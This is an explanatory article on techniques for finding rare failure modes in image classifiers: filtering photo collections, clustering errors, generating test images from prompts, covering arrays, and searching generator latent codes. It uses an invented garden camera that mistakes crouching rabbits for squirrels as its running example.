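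"Natural Adversarial Examples" describes a test set built from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo photos, using the labels and tags that users had supplied. The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photo. They deleted the photo if any crop was classified correctly, or if either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion to appear at most 15 times on the shortlist. Finally, people picked out clear photos that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, this process reduced 81,413 photos to 8,925, and then to a shortlist of 1,452. The researchers chose 80 of these but could have kept hundreds more.

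DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photos, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually scored above 90% on the standard photos of the same classes. The 2% does not estimate accuracy in real-world use, because the researchers had removed the photos that ResNet-50 classified correctly. These results are for networks from 2019, and anyone with a newer classifier would have to repeat the filtering to find the photos it misclassifies.

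The camera's developers would keep every photo tagged "rabbit" that their classifier labels as a squirrel. They would drop the limit of 15, since it would discard most of the photos they want. In a million photos tagged "rabbit", with the camera's usual mix, they could expect about 50 real failures, nearly all of them in the crouching pose. But if one in 1,000 of those photos actually shows a squirrel, they would also keep about 1,000 photos that the classifier had labelled correctly. They would then have to find the pose that the 50 failures share among more than 1,000 photos.

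### Grouping the errors

Clustering methods search for groups of similar photos on which the classifier does badly. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) starts with labelled photos from outside the training set. The network's last layer before the scores turns each photo into a list of numbers (512 in the paper's image tests), and similar photos tend to get similar lists. The method treats each list as a point in space and searches for a region where the loss is high.

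The method gives each photo a weight k = max(1 − τd², 0), where d is the photo's distance from the centre of the region and τ sets how narrow the region is. It then adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a chosen size S. Without this minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst photo. After finding one region, the method discounts the loss there and looks for another. The developer gets a set of photos for each region and has to work out what the photos in each set have in common.

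On a network that predicted gender from faces, the regions the method found contained profile views, young children, shadowed faces, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The method had gender labels but no labels for these groups. A plain list of the images with the highest losses was much less informative. On ImageNet, it included many photos with unexpected labels, such as "pizza" for a photo of a squirrel holding a slice of pizza.

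The camera's hard case, a crouching rabbit, is probably too rare for this method to find. d'Eon and colleagues tried region sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images, because they could see no common theme in the smallest regions. In the camera's test set of 2,000 photos, 2% is 40 photos, and only about one photo in the set shows a crouching rabbit. In early attempts to train a network on its own high-loss regions, regions of 10% of the data made little difference, and regions of 1% made the network's performance fluctuate wildly.

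Rare cases may also be hard to find from the network's own features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make a network ignore variation that does not affect the label. If the camera's network barely registers pose, images of crouching rabbits will be scattered among those of other rabbits. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered such features with a simple method and had mixed results. Drains were visible in 17% of the collapsed lungs in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, but on limb X-rays the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups.

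*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes the features from a different network. For ordinary photos it uses CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and places both in the same space. Domino fits a statistical model that divides labelled photos into groups with similar CLIP features, true labels and predictions. An adjustable setting determines how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. To describe a group, Domino subtracts the average position of the group's main class from the group's own average position, compares the result with the positions of thousands of phrases, and returns the closest phrase.

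Domino's developers tested it on 1,235 problems with a known weak subgroup, using photos, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photos, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for about 35% of the rare subgroups. With trained image classifiers, it did much better overall using CLIP features than using the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a shortcut, presumably because a classifier that relies on a cue also represents that cue in its features.

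Even the rare subgroups in these tests made up 1% to 10% of a class, while crouching rabbits make up 0.1%. For the trained classifiers, a subgroup also counted as weak only if accuracy on it was more than 10 points lower. The camera's classifier is right on 95% of crouching rabbits, so they would not have qualified. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security, and d'Eon and colleagues say the same of theirs.

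### Letting a person steer

If the labelled photos contain too few examples of a subgroup, a developer can look for more in a larger collection. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this called AdaVision. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images with text. It runs the classifier on them, and the user marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, to find similar ones. A small program, trained on the user's marks, lists likely failures first. When a topic stops producing useful results, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, such as conditions that make a stop sign hard to see.

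In a study, 40 participants each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full version of AdaVision and as long with a version that searched by description alone. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. Some discovered that a strong ImageNet classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images of kitchen countertops. Others found that a commercial system missed stop signs partly covered by snow. In a separate comparison, the groups of images that users had found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high as the groups found by Domino. Further training on the failures raised accuracy on new images in the discovered groups from 72.6% to 91.2%.

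For the camera, a developer might type "rabbit crouching with flat ears, seen from behind". If the search returns 100 photos that match this description, the developer can expect about five to fail, and those five may have something more specific in common, such as dry grass behind the rabbit. The developer has to think of the pose, or something close to it, and CLIP has to distinguish it from other poses. The failures are also a poor guide to how often the confusion will occur in use, because the tool is designed to find more of them.

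### Measuring how common an image's features are

The York commonality metric looks for scarcity instead of errors and needs no label for the image it scores. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, use the units in the network's second-to-last layer, each of which is either active or inactive for a given image. They first count how often each unit was active on the training images of each class. When the network classifies a new image, the score is

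commonality = (sum of the counts for the units that are now active) / (sum of the counts for all units)

using the counts for the class that the network has chosen. Suppose a network has four units, with counts for rabbits of 9,000, 8,000, 2,000 and 1,000. An image that activates the first two scores 0.85, and one that activates the last two scores 0.15. People then compare the lowest-scoring images with the highest-scoring ones and look for differences.

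On handwritten digits, 356 test images had unusually low scores, and the network got 11.2% of them wrong, almost 13 times its overall error rate. Low scores were less strongly linked to errors on photos of cats and dogs, where the network got 10.5% of all photos wrong and 17% or 21% of the 190 low-scoring ones, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

Nine small groups of volunteers compared the 25 lowest-scoring cat images with the 25 highest-scoring ones, and six of the groups noticed that the low-scoring cats were light in colour. Samples from the training set confirmed that less than 10% of its cats were light-coloured. Misclassified cats chosen at random had no such obvious theme, so the metric revealed a gap in the training data that the errors alone did not.

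To fill that gap, Paterson and colleagues added 705 photos of light-coloured cats and trained a new network. Errors on the test set fell from 526 to 484, but nearly all of the improvement was on dogs, where errors fell from 302 to 262. Errors on cats only fell from 224 to 222, although the new network corrected nine of the 19 errors on low-scoring cats and made two new ones. For digits, the researchers oversampled existing images instead. Adding 1,000 copies of fours with a closed, triangular top made that shape less prominent among the low-scoring images. The same effect for sevens with a crossbar took 4,000 extra copies, which meant that nearly half of the sevens in the training data had a crossbar.

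The formula has a weakness when used for the camera. If the network labels a crouching rabbit as a squirrel, the score compares it with training photos of squirrels. A rabbit that activates the usual squirrel units will therefore score as common, even though that activation may be why the network mislabeled it.

### Images that the collection lacks

None of these methods can find a photo that isn't in the collection. Hendrycks and colleagues had to go beyond ImageNet's test set because some classes would have had no images left after the first round of filtering. A larger collection reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If one rabbit photo in 10 million shows a rabbit crouching in snow at night, a collection of a million rabbit photos has about a 90% chance of containing none.

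Even a large image collection underrepresents views that people rarely photograph. Owners probably post far more pictures of a rabbit's face than of its back. So when a search for crouching rabbits finds no failures, the developers need to check whether it found any crouching rabbits. If it didn't, they can photograph some or use an image generator in place of the collection, an option that Gao and colleagues mention for their own tool.

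## Generating test images from text descriptions

A text-to-image model generates images from a written description, called a prompt. It is trained on captioned pictures and can combine things that appear only separately in them. If its training pictures include rabbits, crouching animals and snowy gardens at night, a developer can use it to generate a thousand images of rabbits crouching in the snow at night, even if no photo collection has any. The prompt also provides the label for each image, at least until someone checks what the image shows.

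Most of these generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to remove the noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt as the caption. Starting from different noise produces a different picture for the same prompt.

The difficult part is choosing the prompts. "A photo of a rabbit" mostly produces ordinary rabbits, which the camera's classifier identifies correctly. Developers can use the classifier's failures to find better prompts, or they can list the conditions that matter to them and generate images for each one.

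### Captioning the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, let the failures suggest the prompts. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the text-to-image model Imagen and a second model, Flamingo, that describes images in words. They were looking for a description z that makes a confusion more likely. If y is the true class, t the wrong class and f(x) the label that the classifier gives to image x, the condition is

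Pr[f(x) = t | y, z] > Pr[f(x) = t | y]

The right-hand side is the confusion rate on images generated from the class name alone. The left-hand side is the rate on images generated from the class name and the description together. For flies that the classifier mistakes for bees, the search goes as follows:

1. Generate images from "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" until the classifier has labelled 20 of them as bees. This gives the baseline rate.
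2. Group failures that have similar features, so that one description can serve for several images. This step is optional and saves computing time.
3. Have Flamingo describe the failures in short sentences, such as "the background is blurred" or "it is on a yellow flower".
4. Add the description to the original prompt, generate images until 20 more flies have become bees, and compare the new rate with the baseline.
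5. Shorten the description by trying each sentence on its own and then dropping adjectives from the best one. For flies this left "it is on a flower".

The researchers ignored an error if the classifier's three highest-scoring labels included the true class or a closely related one. They picked three true classes at random and chose the wrong class for each by hand.

| Confusion | Words added to the prompt | Rate before | Rate after | Images generated before | Images generated after |
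|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat to snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 9.1 million | 625,000 |
| Fly to bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 1.4 million | 2,800 |
| Crayfish to chainlink fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 4.3 million | 1,200 |

At baseline, the classifier calls a fly a bee in about one image in 70,000, which is rarer than the garden camera's confusion of rabbits with squirrels. None of the three confusions occurred on ImageNet's own test images. Adding five words to the prompt made the fly confusion about 500 times as frequent, so 2,800 images were enough to find 20 examples. The classifier still called only about one in 140 of the flies on flowers a bee, so the flower is far from a complete explanation.

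The same method found failures in 36 other pairs of classes, under a slightly looser definition of failure. Robins were misclassified as hummingbirds in 0.0032% of images generated from the plain prompt, and in 7.35% when the prompt described them as flying. White envelopes with a red dot were misclassified as ping-pong balls three times out of four.

Better classifiers also had the fly problem, but less often. For two Vision Transformers (ViTs, a newer type of network), the baseline failure rate was about 0.0002%. Flowers raised it to 0.023% for one and only 0.0027% for the other. At 0.0027%, a tester who already knew about the flowers would still need about 740,000 images to collect 20 failures.

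### Other generators and real photos

A failure on generated images could come from a quirk of the generator, so Wiles and colleagues made 30 images per prompt with each of two other generators. With DALL·E 2, the classifier labelled nine of the flies on flowers as bees but none of the plain flies, and four of the crayfish in nets as chainlink fences but none of the plain crayfish. With Stable Diffusion, adding the net raised the total number of failures on crayfish from four to 16. Adding flowers raised the total for flies only from one to two, which could easily be chance. Failures rose in all four comparisons, but the rates differed between generators. The classifier labelled 30% of the flies on flowers as bees with DALL·E 2, against 0.72% with Imagen.

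The researchers then took 30 photos per query from Google Images. The classifier labelled no flies as bees in the photos from the plain fly query, but two in those from the query that added flowers. It labelled no crayfish as fences in the plain crayfish photos, but four when the query added nets. These numbers are small. If flowers made no difference, two failures among the 60 fly photos would both be in the flower group about one time in four. If nets made no difference, all four crayfish failures would be in the net group about one time in 18.

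A larger check covered the 36 further pairs, using the first 100 search results per prompt and five ResNet-50 classifiers. For six pairs, the confusion appeared in real photos, and the researchers report that the added description raised its rate. For instance, robins in flight were classified as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the confusion never occurred with either prompt. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to having too few photos, which is plausible for a confusion that occurs once in a thousand images. It cannot explain the result for the envelope with the red dot, where the confusion occurred in 75% of the generated images and none of the photos. Either the search returned few such envelopes, or the confusion has more to do with the images being generated than with the envelopes.

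### Turning a design domain into prompts

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, began with a list. In their method, PromptAttack, experts describe the operational design domain as a set of attributes, each with a few possible values. If Z₁ is the set of viewpoints, Z₂ the set of sizes, and so on, the domain is the product

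Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

which contains every way of picking one value from each set. Each such pick z is a subgroup, and a template turns it into a prompt. For minivans the template was "{viewpoint} view of {size} {color} minivan in front of {weather} {background}", with extra weight on the word "minivan" so that the generator would reliably draw one. There were 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, counting "unspecified" as a value where the researchers allowed it. That makes 18,720 subgroups.

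Testing every subgroup would take a great many images, so Metzen and colleagues used combinatorial testing, which software engineers developed for programs with many settings. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes its main tool, the covering array, as a short list of tests in which every relevant combination of values appears at least once. Metzen and colleagues required any three values from three different attributes to appear together in at least one tested subgroup. For example, one subgroup must include "rear, orange, snowy", with any size and background, and one must include "small, orange, forest", with any values for the other two attributes. Each subgroup has five attributes, so it covers ten such triples at once.

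The resulting list had 1,230 subgroups. It could not have been much shorter, since colour, weather and background alone can combine in 1,170 ways. Stable Diffusion generated 16 images for each subgroup, so the test needed 19,680 images instead of nearly 300,000.

To rank the subgroups for a particular wrong class t, PromptAttack uses the median of the classifier's scores for that class:

R(z, t) = median of f(t | x₁), …, f(t | x₁₆)

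Here f(t | x) is the classifier's score for class t on image x. For errors of any kind, the ranking uses 1 − f(y | x) instead, where y is the true class. Metzen and colleagues chose the median because a generator sometimes draws the wrong thing. If three of the 16 images contain no minivan, they can distort an average badly, but they hardly move the median.

They first tried the method on classifiers with a known fault. They used CLIP to build classifiers that separated cars from trucks, and sabotaged each one so that it tended to fail on one of 100 possible combinations of car colour, car type and background. With 16 or more images per subgroup, the sabotaged combination ranked at or near the top.

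### Small orange minivans in the snow

The researchers then tested five ordinary ImageNet classifiers to find minivans that they would label as other vehicles. For the label "snowplow", the highest-ranking subgroups were these:

| Classifier | Subgroup with the highest median score for "snowplow" | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Rear, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.317 |
| ViT-L/32 | Rear, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.285 |
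| ViT-B/16 | Rear, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.275 |
| ResNet-50 | Centre, large, black, snowy street | 0.187 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Front, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.129 |

ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 images of small orange minivans, seen from the rear in a snowy forest, as snowplows. When Metzen and colleagues changed only one attribute of an ordinary minivan image at a time, the same classifier consistently labelled it a minivan, so testing orange paint, snow and rear views separately would have missed the error. They suggest that the attributes combine to cause it, because snowplows are orange and appear in snowy forests more often than minivans do, and a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough.

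On images generated from the same prompt, VGG16 mistook minivans for snowplows 25% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 1% of the time. The researchers take ConvNeXt-B's success as indirect confirmation that the images really show minivans. This is reasonable, since all the classifiers should have labeled a picture of a snowplow as a snowplow.

They also used CLIP to search LAION-5B for the real pictures that best matched the prompt, filtered the results by hand and kept 16. VGG16 and ResNet-50 labelled eight of these as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, which had failed on 1% of the generated images, failed on six. The 16 pictures were not a random sample, because CLIP selected them for resembling a text about orange vehicles in snow, and there was no comparison group of ordinary minivans from the same collection. If they had been a random sample, the 95% interval for ConvNeXt-B's failure rate would be wide,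 from about 15% to 65%, but still far above 1%. The check confirms that the confusion happens with real pictures. It also means that a developer should not choose ConvNeXt-B because of its 1% failure rate on generated images.

Metzen and colleagues ran a similar search for the error that made Google Photos notorious. They looked for images of people for which either of two classifiers scored "ape" above "homo", ImageNet's label for humans, and tested 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background. Most subgroups caused no problems. The worst subgroup for one classifier was old African men with long hair, with an error rate of up to 25%, while the highest-ranking subgroups for the other were mostly young Arab women. The researchers compared only these two scores and ignored all other classes, so neither classifier would necessarily have output "ape" in normal use.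 They add that the generated men looked similar to one another, and that the fault probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

### Using earlier results to choose the next prompt

A covering array is fixed before any images are generated, so the remaining tests stay the same even if early results show that snow causes errors. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each new subgroup based on earlier results. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest or lowest value of something that takes a lot of resources to measure. It uses a statistical model that needs little compute to predict the measurements not yet made.

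Their expensive measurement was the accuracy of a dog classifier on one subgroup of generated dogs. They began with ten random subgroups and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted accuracy = b + w(viewpoint) + w(colour) + w(time) + w(location) + w(weather)

The model learns a number w for each attribute value, and b is a constant. The program then picks the untested subgroup expected to lower the worst accuracy found so far by the most, generates images for it, measures the accuracy, refits the model and repeats.

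The grid had 1,344 combinations, and 1,032 remained after Le Coz and colleagues removed impossible ones such as a sunny night. To compare search methods, they generated 50 usable images for every remaining combination, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes each. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. It scored 98% on generated images of white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach by day, and 66% on those of blue dogs seen from the rear in foggy mountains at night.

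Bayesian optimisation found all 103 subgroups in the worst tenth after testing roughly 300 to 400 subgroups. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the attributes of the worst subgroups found so far, came second. Combinatorial testing did little better than random selection, but this doesn't count heavily against it, because a covering array is designed to spread tests evenly over the domain rather than concentrate them where the classifier performs badly.

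The linear model adds up the effects of single attributes, so it cannot represent a combination that is much worse than the sum of its parts, as the orange minivan seems to be. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the search might miss a subgroup that is hard for different reasons from the rest. A developer could reasonably run a covering array first and use the remaining computing time for the optimisation.

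### A grid for the rabbit

The developers of the invented garden camera might write down these attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Pose | Sitting upright; crouching with ears flat; standing on its hind legs; hopping |
| Viewpoint | From the front; from the side; from behind; from above |
| Fur | Brown; grey; white; black; ginger |
| Ground | Short lawn; dry grass; bare earth; fallen leaves; paving; snow |
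| Light | Bright sun; overcast; dusk; night, under a lamp |
| Distance | Close up; a few metres away; at the far end of the garden |

There are 4 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 5,760 subgroups. One prompt would be "a realistic photograph of a brown rabbit crouching with its ears flat, seen from behind, on dry grass, at dusk, a few metres away". Covering all triples takes at least 120 subgroups, because ground, fur and one of the four-valued attributes can combine in 6 × 5 × 4 ways. Suppose the tool needs 150. At 16 images each, that makes 2,400 images, which a generator producing 80 a minute can make in half an hour.

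The tested subgroups must include crouching and "from behind" together on each of the six kinds of ground, so at least six subgroups, or 96 images, show the hard case. If the classifier fails on 5% of them, as it does on the real pose, the developers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure and can expect about five.

Testers who copied PromptAttack's ranking would probably overlook these rare confusions. A subgroup of 16 images with a 5% confusion rate typically contains one failure or none, so the median score for "squirrel" stays near zero unless the pose also makes the classifier less sure of the rabbits it gets right. A few bad images barely affect the median, but neither does a rare confusion. The median suits systematic errors that affect a large part of a subgroup. For the camera, it is better to count the "squirrel" outputs for every pair of values, across all the subgroups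 that contain the pair. Crouching seen from behind would then stand out with about five failures, and someone would have to look at each of them.

If the confusion also occurs only with dry grass and at dusk, it depends on four attributes, and a list that covers every combination of three may not include it. Covering every combination of four takes at least 480 subgroups, which is still practical.

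The calculation assumes that generated rabbits are as hard for the classifier as real ones, but they may well be easier. Wiles and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 failed on 16% of ImageNet's test images of Persian cats but only 0.11% of the generated ones. The failure rates were 8% and 0.48% for flies, and 18% and 0.93% for crayfish. The researchers suspect that the generator produces more typical, conservative pictures. Wrong labels in ImageNet probably also account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

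### Searching with and without a list

The search from captions doesn't require anyone to guess in advance that flowers or nets matter. But it can only begin from failures that the generator happens to produce from the class name, and generators produce some kinds of image more often than others. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. At least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. When they named the combinations in the prompts, each made up more than 0.5%, compared with 1% in an even split.

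The Persian cats illustrate this drawback. The automatic search found that a green background raised the rate of misclassification as snow leopards to 0.0032%. When the researchers asked for cats walking in the snow, the rate was 0.016%, five times as high. A person listing likely causes of this confusion might have started with snow. The search presumably missed it because Imagen seldom puts a Persian cat in the snow unless prompted.

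Open-ended search also takes a lot of computation. The camera's confusion occurs in about one in 20,000 rabbit pictures, so collecting 20 failures from the plain prompt would take about 400,000 images, assuming that the generator draws crouching rabbits as often as they appear in gardens. According to Le Coz and colleagues, the test of flies and flowers needed 20 sets of four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Part of that computation went into precisely measuring a very small baseline rate, which PromptAttack does not attempt.

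A list, however, contains only the attributes its writers thought of. An expert would be unlikely to include "has a red dot on it" among the attributes of an envelope. Metzen and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user-supplied tree of attributes, with broad ones such as "the vehicle in front" at the top and finer ones such as its colour or type below. A diffusion model edits real photos that the tested system handles correctly, changing one attribute and leaving the rest of the scene alone. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, then identifies what the failures among the edited images have in common. The next round explores the matching branch of the tree in more detail.

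In one of their tests, a driving system was not supposed to accelerate when a vehicle was close ahead in the same lane. Changing that vehicle's colour to blue or green consistently caused failures, and so did teal, which was not in the tree. In another test, adding a dust storm to pictures from NASA's Mars rovers caused the system to miss big rocks, although the available data contained no dust storms. Starting from a real photo also keeps the original lens, camera height and clutter of the scene, which a prompt has to leave to the generator.

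### Newer generators and language models

Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 date from 2022. Newer generators make more attractive pictures, but not necessarily better test images. Metzen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better for them than versions 2 and 2.1, which tended to spread a car's colour into the background. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports a broader comparison. Researchers trained the same kind of classifier on images from different generators, then tested each classifier on real photos and on new images from the generator that made its training images.

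| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photos | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos (ImageNet) | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen's images is nearly perfect on other Qwen images but almost useless on photos, probably because the newer generators draw each class in a way that makes it easy to tell from the others. The experiment is about training, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. Still, a generator that draws very typical rabbits is a poor source of rabbits that a classifier might mistake for squirrels, so a developer should compare several generators before choosing the latest.

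Language models can now write the prompts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model that also accepts images. The program proposes an attribute that a classifier may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the proposal based on the classifier's scores. After it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes two sets of prompts, one with the attribute and one without, and Flux generates the images. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too close, the program starts another round. In one example, it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by educational settings, then found that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

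Li and colleagues tested the program on 130 models with 18 kinds of built-in faults, and it did better with the self-check than without. On models in real use, it found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding is worrying for use in cars, because people also cross elsewhere. The program looks for whatever raises or lowers the score of one class. To use it for the camera, the developers would have it look for what changes the squirrel score on pictures that all show rabbits.

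When the tested system is a vision-language model asked to name the animal in a picture, the wording of the question can also cause failures. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested eight such models by altering the image, the text and then both, to check whether a failure needed both changes. The check did not confirm 22.5% of the candidate joint failures. The images were altered through a generator's internal codes rather than through prompts. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) concentrates on the questions. A program trained to generate awkward questions exposed 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative.

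*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses generated images to find real ones that make a vision-language model report an object that is not there. One part of the method generates an image that misleads the model, then retrieves real images that resemble it. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, the full method found more than 19,000 groups of similar real images, 950,000 in all, that triggered the error. For the camera, developers could generate an image of a rabbit that the classifier calls a squirrel, then search a photo collection for similar images. Any that the classifier also mislabels would show that the failure occurs on real photos.

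### What a prompt cannot express

Prompts restrict the search to failures that someone can put into words. Wiles and colleagues show a crayfish that the classifier took for a chainlink fence. A person can immediately see why, but Flamingo's description included only the animal's orange color, its two antennae and the fact that it faced the camera. Images generated from that description would show quite different crayfish. Metzen and colleagues give geometric layout as another example. The camera's rabbit may look like a squirrel only when a clump of grass rises behind its back at a certain angle, and a prompt that describes this arrangement is unlikely to produce it.

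The generator also has to follow the prompt. Viewpoint matters most for the camera's hard case, and generators often get it wrong. Many of the "rear view" minivans were shown from the side, and Le Coz and colleagues also noticed dogs shown from the wrong angle. They used CLIP to discard images that did not match their prompt, and for some subgroups had to generate hundreds to keep 50. Equivalent prompts can also produce different pictures. *MetaLogic* (2025) tested Flux and DALL·E 3 and found that changing the order of the parts of a prompt led to mismatched pictures 54% of the time.

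Some cases are also scarce in a generator's training data. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) cites evidence that diffusion models perform poorly on concepts with fewer than 10,000 training examples. Rabbits are common enough, but few captions are likely to mention that a rabbit's ears are flat. If the generator draws crouching rabbits with upright ears, the classifier will label them correctly and the grid will show no failures for the pose. As with a search for photos, the developers have to check that the images show the pose.

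## Searching inside an image generator for inputs that the classifier confuses

Developers can also search without prompts by adjusting the internal code, a list of numbers, that a generator turns into an image. A program changes the code a little at a time to raise the classifier's score for "squirrel", while trying to keep a rabbit in the picture. Developers then don't have to describe the detail that causes the confusion, such as a clump of grass behind the rabbit's back.

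### The objective

Much of this research uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator than the diffusion models described above. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture in a single pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real photos, while the generator learns to produce pictures that are harder to tell apart from them. The latent space is the set of all possible codes, and nearby codes usually produce similar pictures.

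Let z be a code, g(z, rabbit) the picture that the generator makes from it when the requested class is "rabbit", and f(squirrel | x) the tested classifier's score for "squirrel" on picture x. The search looks for the z that maximises

f(squirrel | g(z, rabbit))

while the picture still shows a rabbit and looks plausible. The score is easy to compute, but there is no formula for "still shows a rabbit", so every method needs a substitute for it.

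Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN with an auxiliary classifier, a network that learns to recognise the class of a picture while the generator is in training. For the camera, the quantity that their search minimises would be

L = −log f(squirrel | g(z, rabbit)) + λ₁ · (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(rabbit | g(z, rabbit))

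Here z⁰ is the initial random code, m is the number of values in it, c is the auxiliary classifier's score, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The f term shrinks as the squirrel score rises, and the c term grows when the auxiliary classifier no longer recognises a rabbit. The middle sum stays at zero until some value moves more than ε from its starting point. Song and colleagues included it because otherwise every search might end at the same picture.

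With invented scores, λ₂ = 1 and a code that stays within ε of its start, the loss works out like this:

| Picture | Squirrel score, tested classifier | Rabbit score, auxiliary classifier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rabbit at the start | 0.001 | 0.98 | 6.93 |
| Rabbit that the classifier mistakes for a squirrel | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Actual squirrel | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.62 |

Without the auxiliary classifier, images of actual squirrels would have the lowest loss, so the search would tend to produce them. The auxiliary classifier can be wrong too. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a picture can satisfy it without looking realistic to a person, so people still have to judge the results.

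### One search, step by step

If the developers have full access to the classifier, a search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random code and generate a rabbit. If the classifier already gets it wrong, set it aside as a failure and draw another code.
2. Run both classifiers on the picture and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each value of the code. This takes one backward pass through the classifier and the generator. Training a network uses the same calculation, but here both networks stay fixed and only the code changes.
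4. Move every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Generate a new picture and repeat from step 2 until "squirrel" has the highest score or the allowed number of steps runs out.
6. Show the final picture to people who don't know what the classifier answered.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, used a version without an auxiliary classifier. They assumed that a small enough change does not change the true class, and had people check this afterwards. Their program initially caps the total size of the change at 1. After each step it multiplies the cap by 1.03 and adds 0.1, so the cap reaches about 80 after 100 steps. Because the cap rises slowly, the first failure found is likely to need only a modest change. A search typically took about 100 steps, or around a minute on one graphics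 processor.

Developers who bought their classifier may see only its outputs. They can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and measuring how the score responds, but this takes a separate run for every value. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) compared this method with using gradients directly, on a generator with 9,088 adjustable channels. Finding the most influential channels took 5.5 seconds per picture with gradients and 139.5 seconds without. Changing the channels found with gradients lowered the classifier's raw score by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.06 for those found without, although the results varied widely.

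Other methods don't estimate the gradient. A hill climber makes a random change, keeps it if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. Mimicry, an earlier tool that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, blends the codes of pictures from different classes and adjusts the proportions by trial and selection. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) also searches a GAN's codes without access to the classifier's internals.

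Diffusion models can replace the GAN, with the starting noise as the code. Chen and colleagues say these models make high-quality pictures, but they chose a GAN because diffusion models take a lot of computation and their internal codes don't separate features as well.

### What a success rate of 84% means

Song and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and the gender of faces. All three had been trained to resist small changes to pixels and were 96% to 98% accurate on ordinary test images. For each pair of true and wrong classes, the researchers generated 100 images that the classifier put in the wrong class. Five online workers then labelled each image. The majority chose the intended true class for 85.2% of the handwritten digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces.

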